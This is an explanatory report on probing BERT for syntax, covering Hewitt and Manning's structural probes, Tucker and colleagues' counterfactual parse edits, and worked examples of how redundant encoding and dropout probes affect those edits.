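# Redundant encoding of syntax in language models and dropout probes for testing its use

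## How a parse is read from a language model and then edited

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from the words around them. As it processes a sentence, it turns each word into a long list of numbers. Researchers can recover much of the sentence's grammatical structure from these lists, although nobody taught the model grammar. The model may not use that structure when it produces an answer, however. One way to test this is to alter the numbers until they encode a different structure and see whether the answer changes.

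Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) built such a test in *What if This Modified That?* and found that the edits hardly changed a question-answering model's answers. In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) offered another explanation for this result. A model may hold the same grammatical information in several places, so editing one of them leaves the others, and the answer, unchanged. They repeated the test with a probe trained on randomly masked input (dropout), and this time the edits did change a question-answering model's answers.

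### Two parses of one sentence

"The girl saw the boy with the telescope" can mean that the girl looked through the telescope or that the boy had it with him. The words and their order are the same in both readings. Only the syntax differs, because "with the telescope" modifies "saw" in the first reading and "boy" in the second. A dependency parse records this difference by linking each word to the one word that governs it, except for the root of the tree, which has no governor and is usually the main verb.

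Linguists disagree about some of the links, so every parse follows a particular scheme. The first probes for syntax trees used Stanford Dependencies, which de Marneffe and Manning (2008) explain in *Stanford typed dependencies manual* with nearly the same example. They make "with" depend on "saw" in "I saw a cat with a telescope", and "in" depend on "cat" in "I saw a cat in a hat". By the same rules, "saw" is the root of the girl's sentence in both readings. "Girl" and "boy" depend on "saw", each "the" depends on its noun, and "telescope" depends on "with". The two readings differ only in whether "with" depends on "saw" or "boy".

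The depth of a word in such a tree is the number of links between it and the root. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the shortest path between them.

| | "with" depends on "saw" (the girl has the telescope) | "with" depends on "boy" (the boy has the telescope) |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of "saw" | 0 | 0 |
| Depth of "girl" and of "boy" | 1 | 1 |
| Depth of "with" | 1 | 2 |
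| Depth of "telescope" | 2 | 3 |
| Distance from "saw" to "with" | 1 | 2 |
| Distance from "boy" to "with" | 2 | 1 |
| Distance from "boy" to "telescope" | 3 | 2 |
| Distance from "girl" to "telescope" | 3 | 4 |
| Distance from "girl" to "boy" | 2 | 2 |

Moving the one link changes the depth of three of the eight words ("with", "telescope" and the "the" between them) and 15 of the 28 pairwise distances, each by exactly one. Joining every pair of words at distance 1 recovers the tree, except for the direction of the links. Depths alone don't determine which words are linked, since "with" would still have depth 2 if it depended on "girl".

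### Tokens, layers and embeddings

The experiments of 2021 and 2022 used versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT is a transformer, a network made of a stack of similar layers. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. Each layer then computes a new vector for each token by drawing on the vectors of the other tokens, through a mechanism called attention, and adds the result to the vector that came in. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* that, because of this addition, most of the information in a vector passes from layer to layer and each layer contributes only a difference.

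An embedding is the vector that the model holds for one token at one layer. It has 768 coordinates in the smaller standard version of BERT and 1,024 in the larger. The embedding of "boy" in the telescope sentence differs from its embedding in any other sentence because it contains some information about the context.

BERT learns its general skills by filling in hidden words. Developers can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a particular task. A version fine-tuned for question answering receives a passage and a question, and returns one set of probabilities for the word where the answer starts and another for the word where it ends. The model has no component built for parse trees.

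### The depth and distance probes

Any parse that BERT's embeddings hold is in a form that nobody designed. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for one with a probe, a small network that learns to predict a property from embeddings while the model itself stays fixed. They guessed that part of the embedding space is laid out like the parse tree, so that words close together in the tree are also close together in that part of the space. The rest of the space would be free for other information.

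Their distance probe consists of a single matrix B. It multiplies the embeddings hᵢ and hⱼ of two words by B and takes the squared distance between the results:

d(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

Training adjusts B so that these squared distances match the tree distances in the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed English sentences. For a sentence of n words, it minimises the sum of |tree distance − d(hᵢ, hⱼ)²| over all pairs of words, divided by n². The depth probe is trained the same way, but it has its own matrix and takes one word at a time, matching the squared length ‖Bhᵢ‖² to the word's depth in the tree. Where BERT split a word into pieces, Hewitt and Manning averaged the vectors of the pieces.

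They squared the distance because this worked better in practice, and they left the reason open. Geometry helps explain it. Suppose each link of a tree has its own arrow of length one, at right angles to all the others, and each word sits at the point reached by following the arrows from the root to that word. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between two words is then exactly the number of links between them, and the squared length of a word's vector is its depth. In this layout, the two readings of the telescope sentence differ by one arrow: the noun reading adds the arrow from "saw" to "boy" to the positions of "with", "the" and "telescope", and the other five words stay in place.

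At its best layer, the distance probe on the larger BERT placed 82.5 per cent of the links correctly, against 48.9 per cent for a baseline that attaches every word to its neighbour. The depth probe found the root in up to 90.1 per cent of sentences. B could reduce the embeddings to 64 or 128 dimensions without losing accuracy, so the tree that this probe finds takes up a small part of the embedding space.

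Hewitt and Manning kept the probe linear because a large network could learn to parse by itself from any informative input, so its success would reveal little about BERT. Others found the restriction arbitrary. White and colleagues replaced the linear comparison with a nonlinear one that has the same number of parameters. Their best variant raised the share of correct links in all six languages tested (in Tamil from 48.5 to 57.0 per cent). The embeddings therefore seem to encode some of the syntax in a form that a linear map does not fully capture.

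The editing experiments also used small neural networks as probes. In 2021 Tucker and colleagues compared linear probes with two- and three-layer probes that had 1,024 hidden units per layer and used the ReLU, a non-linear function that sets negative values to zero. In 2022 they used three layers for both depth and distance. Such probes might do their own parsing, but this is less of a worry here because editing provides a check that accuracy doesn't. If changing what the probe detects also changes the model's output in the expected direction, the probe has probably found something the model uses.

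### Presence and use

Without such a check, high accuracy shows only that the embeddings contain syntactic information. Researchers train the probe on correct parses, and it can use any pattern in the embeddings that correlates with syntax. The model's later layers never receive the probe's output, and the probe's score would be the same whether those layers responded to the pattern or ignored it.

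A sentence largely determines its own parse, so a vector that preserves enough about the words and their order can be expected to carry syntactic information too. In one of Hewitt and Manning's baselines, word vectors without any context were passed through a recurrent layer with random, untrained weights. The probe still placed 59.8 per cent of the links correctly and found the root in 64.4 per cent of sentences, mostly through small departures from a plain chain of words. These scores don't show that the random layer uses syntax. BERT's much higher score is good evidence that training puts more syntax into the embeddings, but not that the model uses it. Hewitt acknowledges in his essay on the method, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, that such a study can only establish whether a model encodes a property in a way that the chosen probe can extract.

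The claim that a model uses syntactic information is causal, so establishing it requires an intervention. Tucker and colleagues (2022) define use through the gradient. A model uses syntactic information if the gradient of its output with respect to the part of the embedding that carries this information is not zero, meaning that a small change to that part would change the output.

### Editing the parse

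One possible intervention is to delete the information, as Elazar and colleagues did in 2020 by suppressing the features that a probe relies on. In 2021, Tucker and colleagues instead exchanged one parse for another, which can show whether the model responds and how it responds to a particular structure. Later work, including *Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods* (2024), calls these two approaches nullifying and counterfactual interventions. The exchange produces a counterfactual embedding, an estimate of what the embedding would have been if the sentence had had the other structure. For the telescope sentence, followed by the question "Who had the telescope?", the procedure is as follows.

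1. Choose a layer k and cut the model M in two. The first k layers, Mₖ₋, turn the input into embeddings z. The remaining layers, Mₖ₊, turn z into an answer.
2. Train a probe p on embeddings from layer k, then freeze it.
3. Choose a target parse s′ and write it in the form that the probe predicts. For a distance probe this is the full table of pairwise distances under, say, the reading in which the girl has the telescope.
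4. Start with a copy z′ of the embeddings z. Compute the loss L(p(z′), s′), which measures how far the probe's prediction is from the target, and its gradient with respect to z′, written ∇L(p(z′), s′). The gradient points in the direction in which the loss grows fastest, so take a small step the other way. Repeat this many times.
5. Stop when the prediction is close enough to the target, or when it no longer improves.
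6. Feed z′ into Mₖ₊ in place of z and record the answer. Then go back to the original z and do the same for the other parse.

The fourth step works like training a neural network, except that it adjusts the embeddings and keeps the weights of the model and probe fixed. Suppose the probe puts "with" and "saw" at distance 2 and the target is 1. For a linear probe, the gradient of their squared distance with respect to the embedding of "with" is 2BᵀB(h_with − h_saw), and a step against it reduces the distance the probe measures between the two words. Other pairs of words have targets too, and they affect the same update. The target distance between "with" and "boy" is 2, so if the probe has them at 1, they must move apart.

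The stopping rule determines how far an edit goes. In 2021 the researchers stopped after 5,000 consecutive steps without improvement. In 2022 they stopped when the remaining loss, which they called the counterfactual loss, fell to a chosen value such as 0.05. A lower value means a longer edit and a closer match between the probe's prediction and the target. They had trained their probes on single sentences, but a question-answering model takes in a passage and a question together, so they edited only the embeddings of the ambiguous sentence and then recombined them with the unedited embeddings of the question.

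If the model uses the parse, an edit towards the first reading should make an answer that starts with "the girl" more probable, and an edit towards the second should do the same for "the boy". The causal effect is the difference between these two outputs. This is a better measure than comparing an edited run with an unedited one, because almost any disturbance of the embeddings might shift the answer somewhat, but only a model that uses the parse should shift its answer towards whichever reading the edit targets.

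Reviewers of the 2021 paper compared the edits to adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to an image, also found by following a gradient, make a classifier give a wrong label. Tucker and colleagues answered that their sentences are ambiguous by design and that both target parses are valid, so the edit moves the model between two legitimate interpretations and never towards an error. That is a fair defence of the target parses, but it does not guarantee that the model could have produced the edited vector from a real sentence.

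### Two readings of a null result

Sometimes the answer barely changes, whichever parse the edit targets. The model may not use syntax for this task, in which case the result is a true negative. Or the model may use syntax, but the edit failed to change whatever its later layers depend on, which makes the result a false negative.

The output alone cannot distinguish the two cases, because it doesn't change in either. Inspecting the edited embeddings helps only a little. Tucker, Qian and Levy drew the trees that their probe recovered from the edited embeddings of the question-answering model and found the structures they had aimed for, which rules out the possibility that the edit stopped too early. But the same probe had guided the edit, so the trees don't show whether the layers after k received the new parse in a form that affects their computation. The researchers therefore concluded only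 that the poor results suggested the model had not learned to use the syntax that the probe detected.

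## The first parse edits and the question-answering model that did not respond

Tucker and colleagues edited two models in 2021. One was a question-answering model, a BERT fine-tuned on SQuAD, which is a collection of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles in which every answer is a stretch of the article's text. The other was the larger BERT with only its general training, which predicts hidden words. The edits moved the hidden-word predictions in the expected direction, which shows that the method can work, but they barely moved the question-answering model's answers.

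The researchers distinguished the features of an embedding that the probe uses to compute a parse from those that the later layers use to compute the output. The edits were meant to test whether the two sets overlap.

### The ambiguous sentences

The researchers wrote two sets of test sentences, or suites, for each model, and chose sentences in which the output reveals the parse.

| Suite | Model | Sentences | Example | Output under each parse |
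|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Masked-word | 243 | The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling. | "were" if she saw both; "was" if "the dog" begins a new clause |
| NP/Z | Masked-word | 60 | When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran. | a noun or pronoun such as "she" if the dog scratched the vet; an adverb such as "immediately" if the vet ran |
| Relative clause | Question-answering | 192 | The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge. Who was desperate? | an answer starting with "the smart women" if both groups were desperate; "rich men" if only the men were |
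| Prepositional phrase | Question-answering | 144 | The girl saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope? | "the girl" or "the boy" |

NP/Z stands for "noun phrase or zero", because the first verb can take the next noun phrase as its object or have no object. Psycholinguists have long used such sentences to study how readers recover from a wrong first guess. Of the 60 sentences, 24 came from a reading study by Tabor and Hutchins and 36 were new. The two groups gave similar results.

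Most of the sentences come from templates. The 243 coordination sentences are all the combinations of three words in each of five slots, including "The child feared the building and the truck ___ orange". This keeps the grammar constant, but the results depend on a few sentence patterns and a small vocabulary. The sentences also differ in how ambiguous they are. The prepositional suite pairs "saw" with "telescope" but also "buried" with "shovel", and anyone asked who had the shovel when the woman buried the dog will give the more plausible answer regardless of how they parse the sentence.

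### Probes, edits and measurements

Tucker and colleagues trained four probes on each of 25 layers in each model, using 5,000 entries of the Penn Treebank. The larger BERT has 24 layers, so the count presumably includes the vectors that enter the first one. The four probes were a linear depth probe, a linear distance probe, a two-layer distance probe, and a three-layer distance probe. They also tried depth probes with more layers, which behaved much like the linear one.

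They made the edits with Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each coordinate, at a learning rate of 0.0001. They stopped each edit after 5,000 steps without improvement, though limits as low as 50 gave similar results in brief trials. A single edit took less than a minute on a desktop graphics card, and running edits in batches of 80 brought the average below a second. This speed was useful because the four suites required about 128,000 edits, covering two parses of every sentence for each of four probes at each of 25 layers.

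For the masked-word model, they considered only a short list of candidate words and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one. The coordination candidates were "was", "is", "were", "are" and "as". For NP/Z, they took the 18 likeliest words from the model's predictions on original and edited embeddings and sorted them by the parse they implied. The rescaled figures show how probability shifts between words that imply different parses, but not how much of the model's total probability went to the candidates.

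For the question-answering model, they added up the probabilities of all answers that start in the first noun phrase, using the start because "the smart women and rich men" and "rich men" end on the same word. They did not rescale these sums because the model rarely gave more than 1 per cent probability to a start outside the two noun phrases.

The researchers used one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank tests with a threshold of p < 0.01 to decide whether a shift was significant. This test takes the difference between two conditions for each sentence, ranks the differences by size, and checks whether those in the predicted direction outweigh the others. They compared edited embeddings with the originals, and edits towards one parse with edits towards the other. A significant result means that the shift is consistent across sentences, though it may be small. With 25 layers to test, a single layer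 could pass by chance, so a long run of significant neighbouring layers is more convincing.

### The masked-word model responded

The three-layer distance probe produced such runs in both suites. In the coordination suite, edits towards the plural parse made plural verbs significantly more probable in layers 6 to 14 and in some others. In layers 4 to 21, the increase was larger than with edits towards the singular parse. In the NP/Z suite, edits towards the adverb parse made adverbs more probable in layers 4 to 13. In layers 5 to 19, the change was larger than with edits towards the noun parse.

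The two NP/Z ranges differ at both ends. At layer 4 the adverb edit made adverbs more probable, but not significantly more than the noun edit did, so the rise may have been a side effect of disturbing the embeddings. In layers 14 to 19 adverbs were no longer more probable after the adverb edit than they were originally, but they were still more probable than after the noun edit. Both edits may have had a shared effect in those layers that masked the effect of the parse. In the last few layers the choice of parse made no reliable difference, perhaps because too little computation remains for the other words to influence the blank.

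Tucker and colleagues looked more closely at one sentence, "as the author wrote the book ___ grew". With the original embeddings, the model favoured "it" or "they". Editing the layer 5 embeddings toward the noun parse made nouns and pronouns more probable, and editing them toward the adverb parse did the same for words such as "suddenly". The trees that the probe recovered from the two edited versions differ in one link, which joins "book" to "wrote" under the noun parse and to "grew" under the adverb parse.

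This link also suggests why depth might be a poor guide for an edit. Moving it changes the distances between 12 of the 28 pairs of words, but the depths of only "book" and the "the" before it. Depths also don't determine which words are linked, as in the telescope sentence.

Edits with the depth probe did not produce consistent changes in either suite. Tucker and colleagues concluded that the masked-word model appears to use a distance-based representation of syntax. The distance results support that well. The contrast with depth is less secure because it relies on a null result, and in 2022 the group obtained effects with depth probes trained with dropout.

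Edits made with the linear distance probe also moved the predictions in the right direction, but by less than edits made with the two- and three-layer probes. The researchers took this as a reason to doubt the usual advice that probes should be as simple as possible. Their argument has some force, because if the extra layers only helped the probe do its own parsing, there would be no reason to expect its edits to have a larger effect on the model.

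### The question-answering model did not

The probes also recovered syntax accurately from the question-answering model's embeddings, so there was a parse to edit. But on both suites, the answer depended more on the layer where the researchers inserted the edited embeddings than on the parse they had aimed for. The edits seem to have affected the answer more by disturbing the network, to a degree that varied with the layer, than by changing the parse. These results are for the three-layer distance probe, which had worked best on the masked-word model. The other probes did no better.

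In the relative-clause suite, the model strongly preferred one reading from the start. The axes of the published plots run from roughly 0.83 to 0.92, so most of the probability stayed on answers that begin with the first noun phrase ("the smart women"), whichever parse the edit targeted. That probability could rise only slightly when edits targeted the reading in which both groups were desperate, but it had plenty of room to fall when they targeted the other reading, and it did not fall consistently.

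Tucker and colleagues admitted that these results could not prove that the model made no use of the detected syntax, but they thought fine-tuning might have led the model not to use it. In support, they cited *Linking artificial and human neural representations of language* (Gauthier and Levy, 2019), which found that fine-tuning makes BERT's representations less like those of the human brain.

That support is indirect. Gauthier and Levy used brain scans of eight people reading 384 sentences, and tested how well a linear map from the scans could predict BERT's vector for each sentence. Fine-tuning BERT on ordinary language tasks, including question answering, made the predictions worse on average. But the predictions improved when the researchers trained BERT on paragraphs with their words shuffled, even though a structural probe showed that this training had removed much of the syntactic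 information. A poorer match with brain data therefore does not show that a model has lost syntactic information or that it has stopped using it.

More direct evidence comes from probing BERT before and after fine-tuning. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020) found that BERT keeps most of its syntactic information when fine-tuned on SQuAD. A classifier that labels dependency links scored 95.5 out of 100 on the smaller BERT before fine-tuning and about 93 after, compared with about 77 on a BERT with random weights. Structural probes lost only a little accuracy, mainly at the final layer. *On the Evolution of Syntactic Information Encoded by BERT's Contextualized Representations* (Pérez-Mayos, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) tracked the smaller BERT during fine-tuning with probes at its seventh layer. As the model learned to answer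 questions, the share of correctly recovered links gradually fell, but the ordering of words by tree distance stayed stable.

These findings make it unlikely that fine-tuning had erased the parse, but they are weaker evidence about whether the model still used it. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues expected fine-tuning to preserve syntax only when the task benefits from it, and on that reasoning its survival would suggest that the model uses it. However, Merchant and colleagues found that training on SQuAD mostly changes BERT's top layers, so syntax in the lower and middle layers could survive simply because the training hardly changes them. They concluded that the information may remain available without affecting the final predictions, which is compatible with the explanation Tucker and colleagues proposed.

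### What remained open

The trees that the probe recovered had ruled out an edit that stopped too early, and the masked-word model's response shows that a completed edit can affect a BERT's output. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025), a later study of syntactic probes, describes the effects in the 2021 work as not robust across models or probes. That is a fair summary, but the difference between the models is hard to interpret because they shared no test suite. The masked-word model was tested on coordination and NP/Z sentences, while the question-answering model was tested on relative clauses and prepositional phrases. Fine-tuning may explain the difference, or BERT may rely less on syntax for relative-clause and prepositional-phrase ambiguities, with or without fine-tuning.

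The edits also assume that a model settles on one parse at a time, and it may not. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) tested a model that reads from left to right, using probes that assign a probability to each possible link between words. After an opening such as "After the politician signed the bill", the probes gave a higher probability to the reading in which the politician signed the bill, but they also gave the alternative a moderate probability. BERT sees the whole sentence at once, so the result may not apply to it. Still, the sentences in the question-answering suites remain ambiguous to the end, and a distance probe returns only one set of distances, so it could indicate the new parse while the embeddings still contained evidence for the old one.

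The question-answering model may have failed to respond partly because the probes were undertrained. In 2022 Tucker and colleagues noted that the earlier work had trained the probes for at most 30 passes through the data, and that allowing up to 100 made them more accurate. But even better-trained probes might not produce a response if the model encodes the same parse in more than one place, a possibility the group investigated with dropout probes.

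## Why one copy can hide the others, and what dropout changes

A probe and a model can rely on the parse in different parts of an embedding. Tucker and colleagues explained the problem in 2022 with a simplified example. The lower layers of a model turn a sentence into an embedding made of two identical vectors, one after the other, each containing the full parse. The layers above use only copy 1. A probe can predict the parse perfectly from either copy, and nothing in its training favors the one the model uses. If the probe learns to use only copy 2, the gradient of its loss with respect to copy 1 is zero, so editing the embedding along the gradient changes only copy 2. The probe's prediction switches to the new parse but the model's answer stays the same, which is a false negative because the model does use the parse.

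### The two copies in numbers

The 2022 paper describes this case without numbers. This report adds the arithmetic below, and the later variations on it, as an illustration.

Let +1 stand for the reading in which the girl has the telescope and −1 for the reading in which the boy has it. Each copy stores this number in one coordinate, so the embedding of a sentence with the first reading is z = (1, 1). The linear probe predicts w₁z₁ + w₂z₂. Suppose it has learned the weights (0, 1), so it correctly predicts +1 for this sentence. We then edit z to change the prediction to −1.

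The prediction changes with each coordinate at a rate equal to that coordinate's weight, so a gradient step moves the embedding along the probe's weights. Here, only the second coordinate moves. The edit ends at (1, −1), where the prediction is −1 and the loss is zero. The model's output now depends on how its later layers combine the copies.

| What the model reads | Before the edit (1, 1) | Copy 2 edited (1, −1) | Copy 1 edited (−1, 1) | Both edited (−1, −1) |
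|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| The mean of the copies | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| The maximum of the copies | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Neither copy (it answers +1 from another cue) | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

After the probe's edit, the model that reads copy 1 and the model that reads the maximum still return +1, as does the model that ignores the parse. The output of the model that reads the mean drops to 0, which is half of the full change. Redundancy can therefore weaken an effect without removing it, so a small effect does not show that the model makes little use of syntax.

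### A copy the model ignores, or several that suffice

The two unchanged outputs have different causes. In the model that reads copy 1, the output would have changed if the probe had used copy 1, so the problem is a mismatch between probe and model. In the model that reads the maximum, either copy is enough to produce the output, so no probe that edits only one copy would change it. Tucker and colleagues built their example around the mismatch. Philosophers have long discussed the second case, which they call overdetermination, where an effect has several causes that are each sufficient on their own.

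In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that overdetermination is a general problem for research that intervenes on neural networks. Such research usually relies on a counterfactual idea of causation, in which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Philosophers test this idea with an example in which two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have broken the bottle without the other, so by this standard neither throw is a cause. An experimenter who switches off one neuron at a time can likewise miss both causes when two neurons have similar effects on a third whose response has already levelled off.

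Mueller cites the 2022 syntax paper as evidence that redundancy is common in trained networks, even for abstract properties. He describes the property as syntactic agreement, but the paper measured information about how deep words sit in the parse tree. Redundant storage also doesn't establish overdetermination, which requires later layers to respond to more than one copy. Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components of a network push towards the same output, their contributions often add up, so each has a measurable effect. This is similar to the model that reads the mean, where editing one copy has a reduced effect instead of none.

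Researchers have found a related pattern, which philosophers call preemption, in which one cause suppresses another that would otherwise have produced the same effect. Mueller's examples include "backup heads", parts of a transformer's attention mechanism that take over when an experimenter disables the parts normally responsible. A parse edit might not trigger such a backup, because it replaces the information in the leading copy rather than deleting it. Parse edits closely resemble methods that edit embeddings with a classifier's gradient, and Mueller leaves open how these problems affect those methods.

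Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, draws the same lesson for philosophers who want to know whether language models have internal representations. If an intervention on some activations leaves the behaviour unchanged, those activations may still have played a causal role. Yetman suggests rerunning the model on the same input and testing each candidate cause in turn. But separate tests can't distinguish the model that reads the maximum from the model that reads neither copy. In the table, editing either copy alone leaves the output of both models at +1, and only editing both copies at once distinguishes them.

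Mueller recommends intervening on sets of components and testing in both directions, by removing a signal where it is present and adding it where it is absent. Testing in both directions also works in the example. If the embedding starts at (−1, −1), changing copy 2 to +1 raises the maximum from −1 to +1, so editing one copy is enough to show that the model uses the parse. Tucker and colleagues did edit towards both parses, but from the same starting embedding. If that embedding is already at (1, 1), the edit towards +1 changes nothing and the edit towards −1 leaves the maximum at +1, so the measured causal effect is zero. This kind of overdetermination would be more likely to go undetected in a suite where the model favours the same reading of nearly every sentence, as it did with the relative clauses in 2021.

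An edit that changes every copy would deal with both mismatch and overdetermination, if it changes each copy enough. A probe can guide such an edit only if its prediction depends on every copy.

### Many probes in one

Tucker and colleagues began with the idea of training many probes, each on a different subset of the embedding's coordinates. A probe trained without copy 2 has to use copy 1, and vice versa. Together, the probes would use all the coordinates that carry information about the parse. But 768 coordinates have 2⁷⁶⁸ subsets, far too many to train a probe on each.

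*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) introduced dropout to reduce overfitting. During training, dropout omits a random half of a network's hidden units on each example, so no unit can rely on particular others being present. The paper also describes dropout as an efficient way to average many networks that share weights. For a network with one hidden layer and a softmax output, running the full network once with suitably reduced weights gives exactly the geometric mean of the probabilities from all the networks that dropout can produce. In deeper networks the averaging is only approximate, as *Maxout Networks* (2013) notes.

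Tucker and colleagues placed a dropout layer in front of the probe, so it masks coordinates of the embedding and does not change the language model. Each training batch gets a new random mask. When they use the trained probe to edit an embedding, they switch the masking off, so the gradient can reach every coordinate the probe learned to use.

The two-coordinate example shows how much accuracy the approximation loses. With a dropout rate of α = 0.4, the probe receives both copies 36 per cent of the time, only copy 1 24 per cent of the time, only copy 2 another 24 per cent, and neither 16 per cent. A separate probe for each case could predict the parse perfectly unless both copies were dropped. A single probe has to use the same weights in every case, so its best predictions are 1.25 with both copies and 0.625 with one, although the correct value is 1 in both cases.

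### The weights that dropout favours

Those predictions follow from the weights that minimise the probe's average error. Let s be the parse, which is +1 or −1, so both coordinates equal s. The usual form of dropout sets each coordinate to zero with probability α and divides the surviving coordinates by 1 − α, which keeps their average unchanged. Each coordinate is therefore multiplied by a random factor with mean 1 and variance

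λ = α / (1 − α).

The expected squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance that the masking adds:

(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²).

The first term is the ordinary error on unmasked embeddings. It is zero whenever the weights add up to 1, whether they are (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) or (3, −2). The second term makes uneven weights more expensive: (0, 1) costs λ, while (0.5, 0.5) costs half as much. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

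1 − w₁ − w₂ = λw₁ = λw₂, and therefore w₁ = w₂ = 1 / (2 + λ).

At α = 0.4, λ is 0.667 and each weight is 0.375. The probe now uses both copies equally.

Without dropout, the final weights depend on where training starts. Both coordinates always have the same value, so each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount and the difference between them stays constant. A probe that starts at (−0.5, 0.5) ends at (0, 1), but one that starts at (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5) and uses both copies. According to the 2022 argument, a probe may pick a copy arbitrarily, but a linear probe with perfect copies does this only if its weights start far apart.

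*Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (Li, Schmidt-Hieber and Wu, 2024) proves that dropout removes this dependence on the starting point in linear regression with any number of inputs, even if some duplicate others. If two training runs use the same sequence of masks and a small enough learning rate, the expected difference between their weights shrinks exponentially, wherever the runs began. The theorem assumes that no input is always zero. With a fixed learning rate, the weights keep fluctuating around a solution that does not depend on the starting point. In the two-copy example, the paper's formula gives the same 0.375 once the weights are rescaled for use without masking.

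The initial imbalance may take time to disappear. In the example, at α = 0.4, the average difference between the two weights shrinks a quarter as fast as their sum approaches its final value. At α = 0.1, it shrinks one nineteenth as fast. If training stops once the predictions no longer improve, some of the imbalance could remain, particularly at low dropout rates.

A standard probe ignores a copy more reliably when that copy is noisier than the other. Suppose copy 2 equals the parse exactly, and copy 1 equals the parse plus a random error with variance 0.25. Without dropout, the best weights are now (0, 1) regardless of the starting point, because any use of copy 1 adds error. With dropout at α = 0.4, the best weights are about (0.27, 0.44), because copy 1 is useful whenever the mask hides copy 2. A full edit of the embedding (1, 1) then ends near (−0.74, −1.83), so both copies change sign.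 Using the noisy copy makes the dropout probe less accurate than the standard probe, which fits Tucker and colleagues' finding that dropout lowered their probes' parsing scores.

### Why the edits overshoot

For two perfect copies, the dropout probe's weights are (0.375, 0.375), so with masking switched off it predicts only 0.75 for the embedding (1, 1). A real sentence with the other parse has the embedding (−1, −1). An edit that brings the prediction to −1 flips both copies but overshoots these values by a third, ending at about (−1.33, −1.33). Stopping the edit at a prediction of −0.75 would give exactly (−1, −1).

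A lower stopping value therefore doesn't always produce a more realistic embedding. Part of the extra distance compensates for the smaller predictions that dropout causes, and it could increase the model's response by making the parse signal stronger than it ever is in an ordinary sentence. This overshoot shrinks as the number of copies grows. With n equal copies, each weight is 1/(n + λ) and the edit ends at −(n + λ)/n, which is −1.07 for ten copies at the same dropout rate.

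### Copies of different sizes

The copies so far had the same size. Now let the second be three times larger, so that the two parses have the embeddings (1, 3) and (−1, −3). The masking then adds more variance through the larger coordinate, and the expected error becomes

(1 − w₁ − 3w₂)² + λ(w₁² + 9w₂²).

At α = 0.4 the best weights are (0.375, 0.125). Each copy still contributes 0.375 to the prediction, but the larger copy has a third of the smaller one's weight. The edit moves each copy in proportion to its weight, so the larger copy moves a third as far as the smaller one, although it has three times as far to go. Plain gradient descent reaches a prediction of −1 at (−3.2, 1.6), where the smaller copy has flipped far past its natural value and the larger copy still indicates the original parse.

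*Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) explains where these weights come from. It treats dropout as a penalty on a model's weights and compares it with weight decay (also called ridge or L₂ regularisation), which adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss. For linear regression, dropout has the same effect as weight decay after rescaling every input to a common size. Without that rescaling, weight decay favours large inputs, because they need smaller weights to make the same contribution. Dropout removes this advantage. That is useful when an input's scale depends only on how it was measured, but it doesn't help an edit that has to move each copy in proportion to its size.

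The edit also depends on the optimiser. Tucker and colleagues (2021) used Adam, which adapts its step sizes and so would move both coordinates here by roughly equal amounts, however different their weights. The table compares the possible edits of (1, 3).

| How the probe was trained | Weights | How the edit moves | Embedding when the prediction reaches −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, α = 0.4 | (0.375, 0.125) | Along the gradient | (−3.2, 1.6) |
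| Dropout, α = 0.4 | (0.375, 0.125) | Equal steps in each coordinate | (−2.5, −0.5) |
| Weight decay, λ = 0.667 | (0.094, 0.281) | Along the gradient | (−1.07, −3.2) |
| No penalty, starting from zero | (0.1, 0.3) | Along the gradient | (−1, −3) |

With equal steps both copies change sign, but the smaller one goes two and a half times too far and the larger one covers only a sixth of the natural distance beyond zero. A probe trained with weight decay brings the embedding close to that of the other parse, and a probe that starts from zero weights and trains without any penalty brings it there exactly. The weights of both probes stay proportional to the sizes of the copies, and the copies have to move in that same proportion.

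These results depend on how much the copies differ in size. At this dropout rate, a plain gradient edit flips both copies as long as the larger is less than about 1.9 times the size of the smaller. Using equal steps raises this limit to about 3.7 times.

The example does not show that weight decay is better for real probes, because it has no noise, and noise is one of the main reasons a probe puts little weight on a copy. The relation between the two penalties is also more complicated outside linear regression. Wager and colleagues found that in logistic regression, where a model predicts the probability of a class, dropout penalizes weights less on inputs that are usually zero but highly informative when they are not. For linear classifiers, *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (2014) proves that the dropout penalty can fall as a single weight grows, and constructs some data sources where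 dropout works better and others where weight decay does.

The 2022 probes had three layers, so their weights cannot be worked out this way. The example shows only that a probe can give weight to every copy and still guide an edit that leaves one copy encoding the old parse.

### Whether the probe covers everything the model uses

Tucker and colleagues make a stronger claim for their design. They argue that if a probe uses all the activations that carry information about syntax, it must use every activation through which the model uses syntax. An edit guided by the probe would then update all of those activations and so change the model's output.

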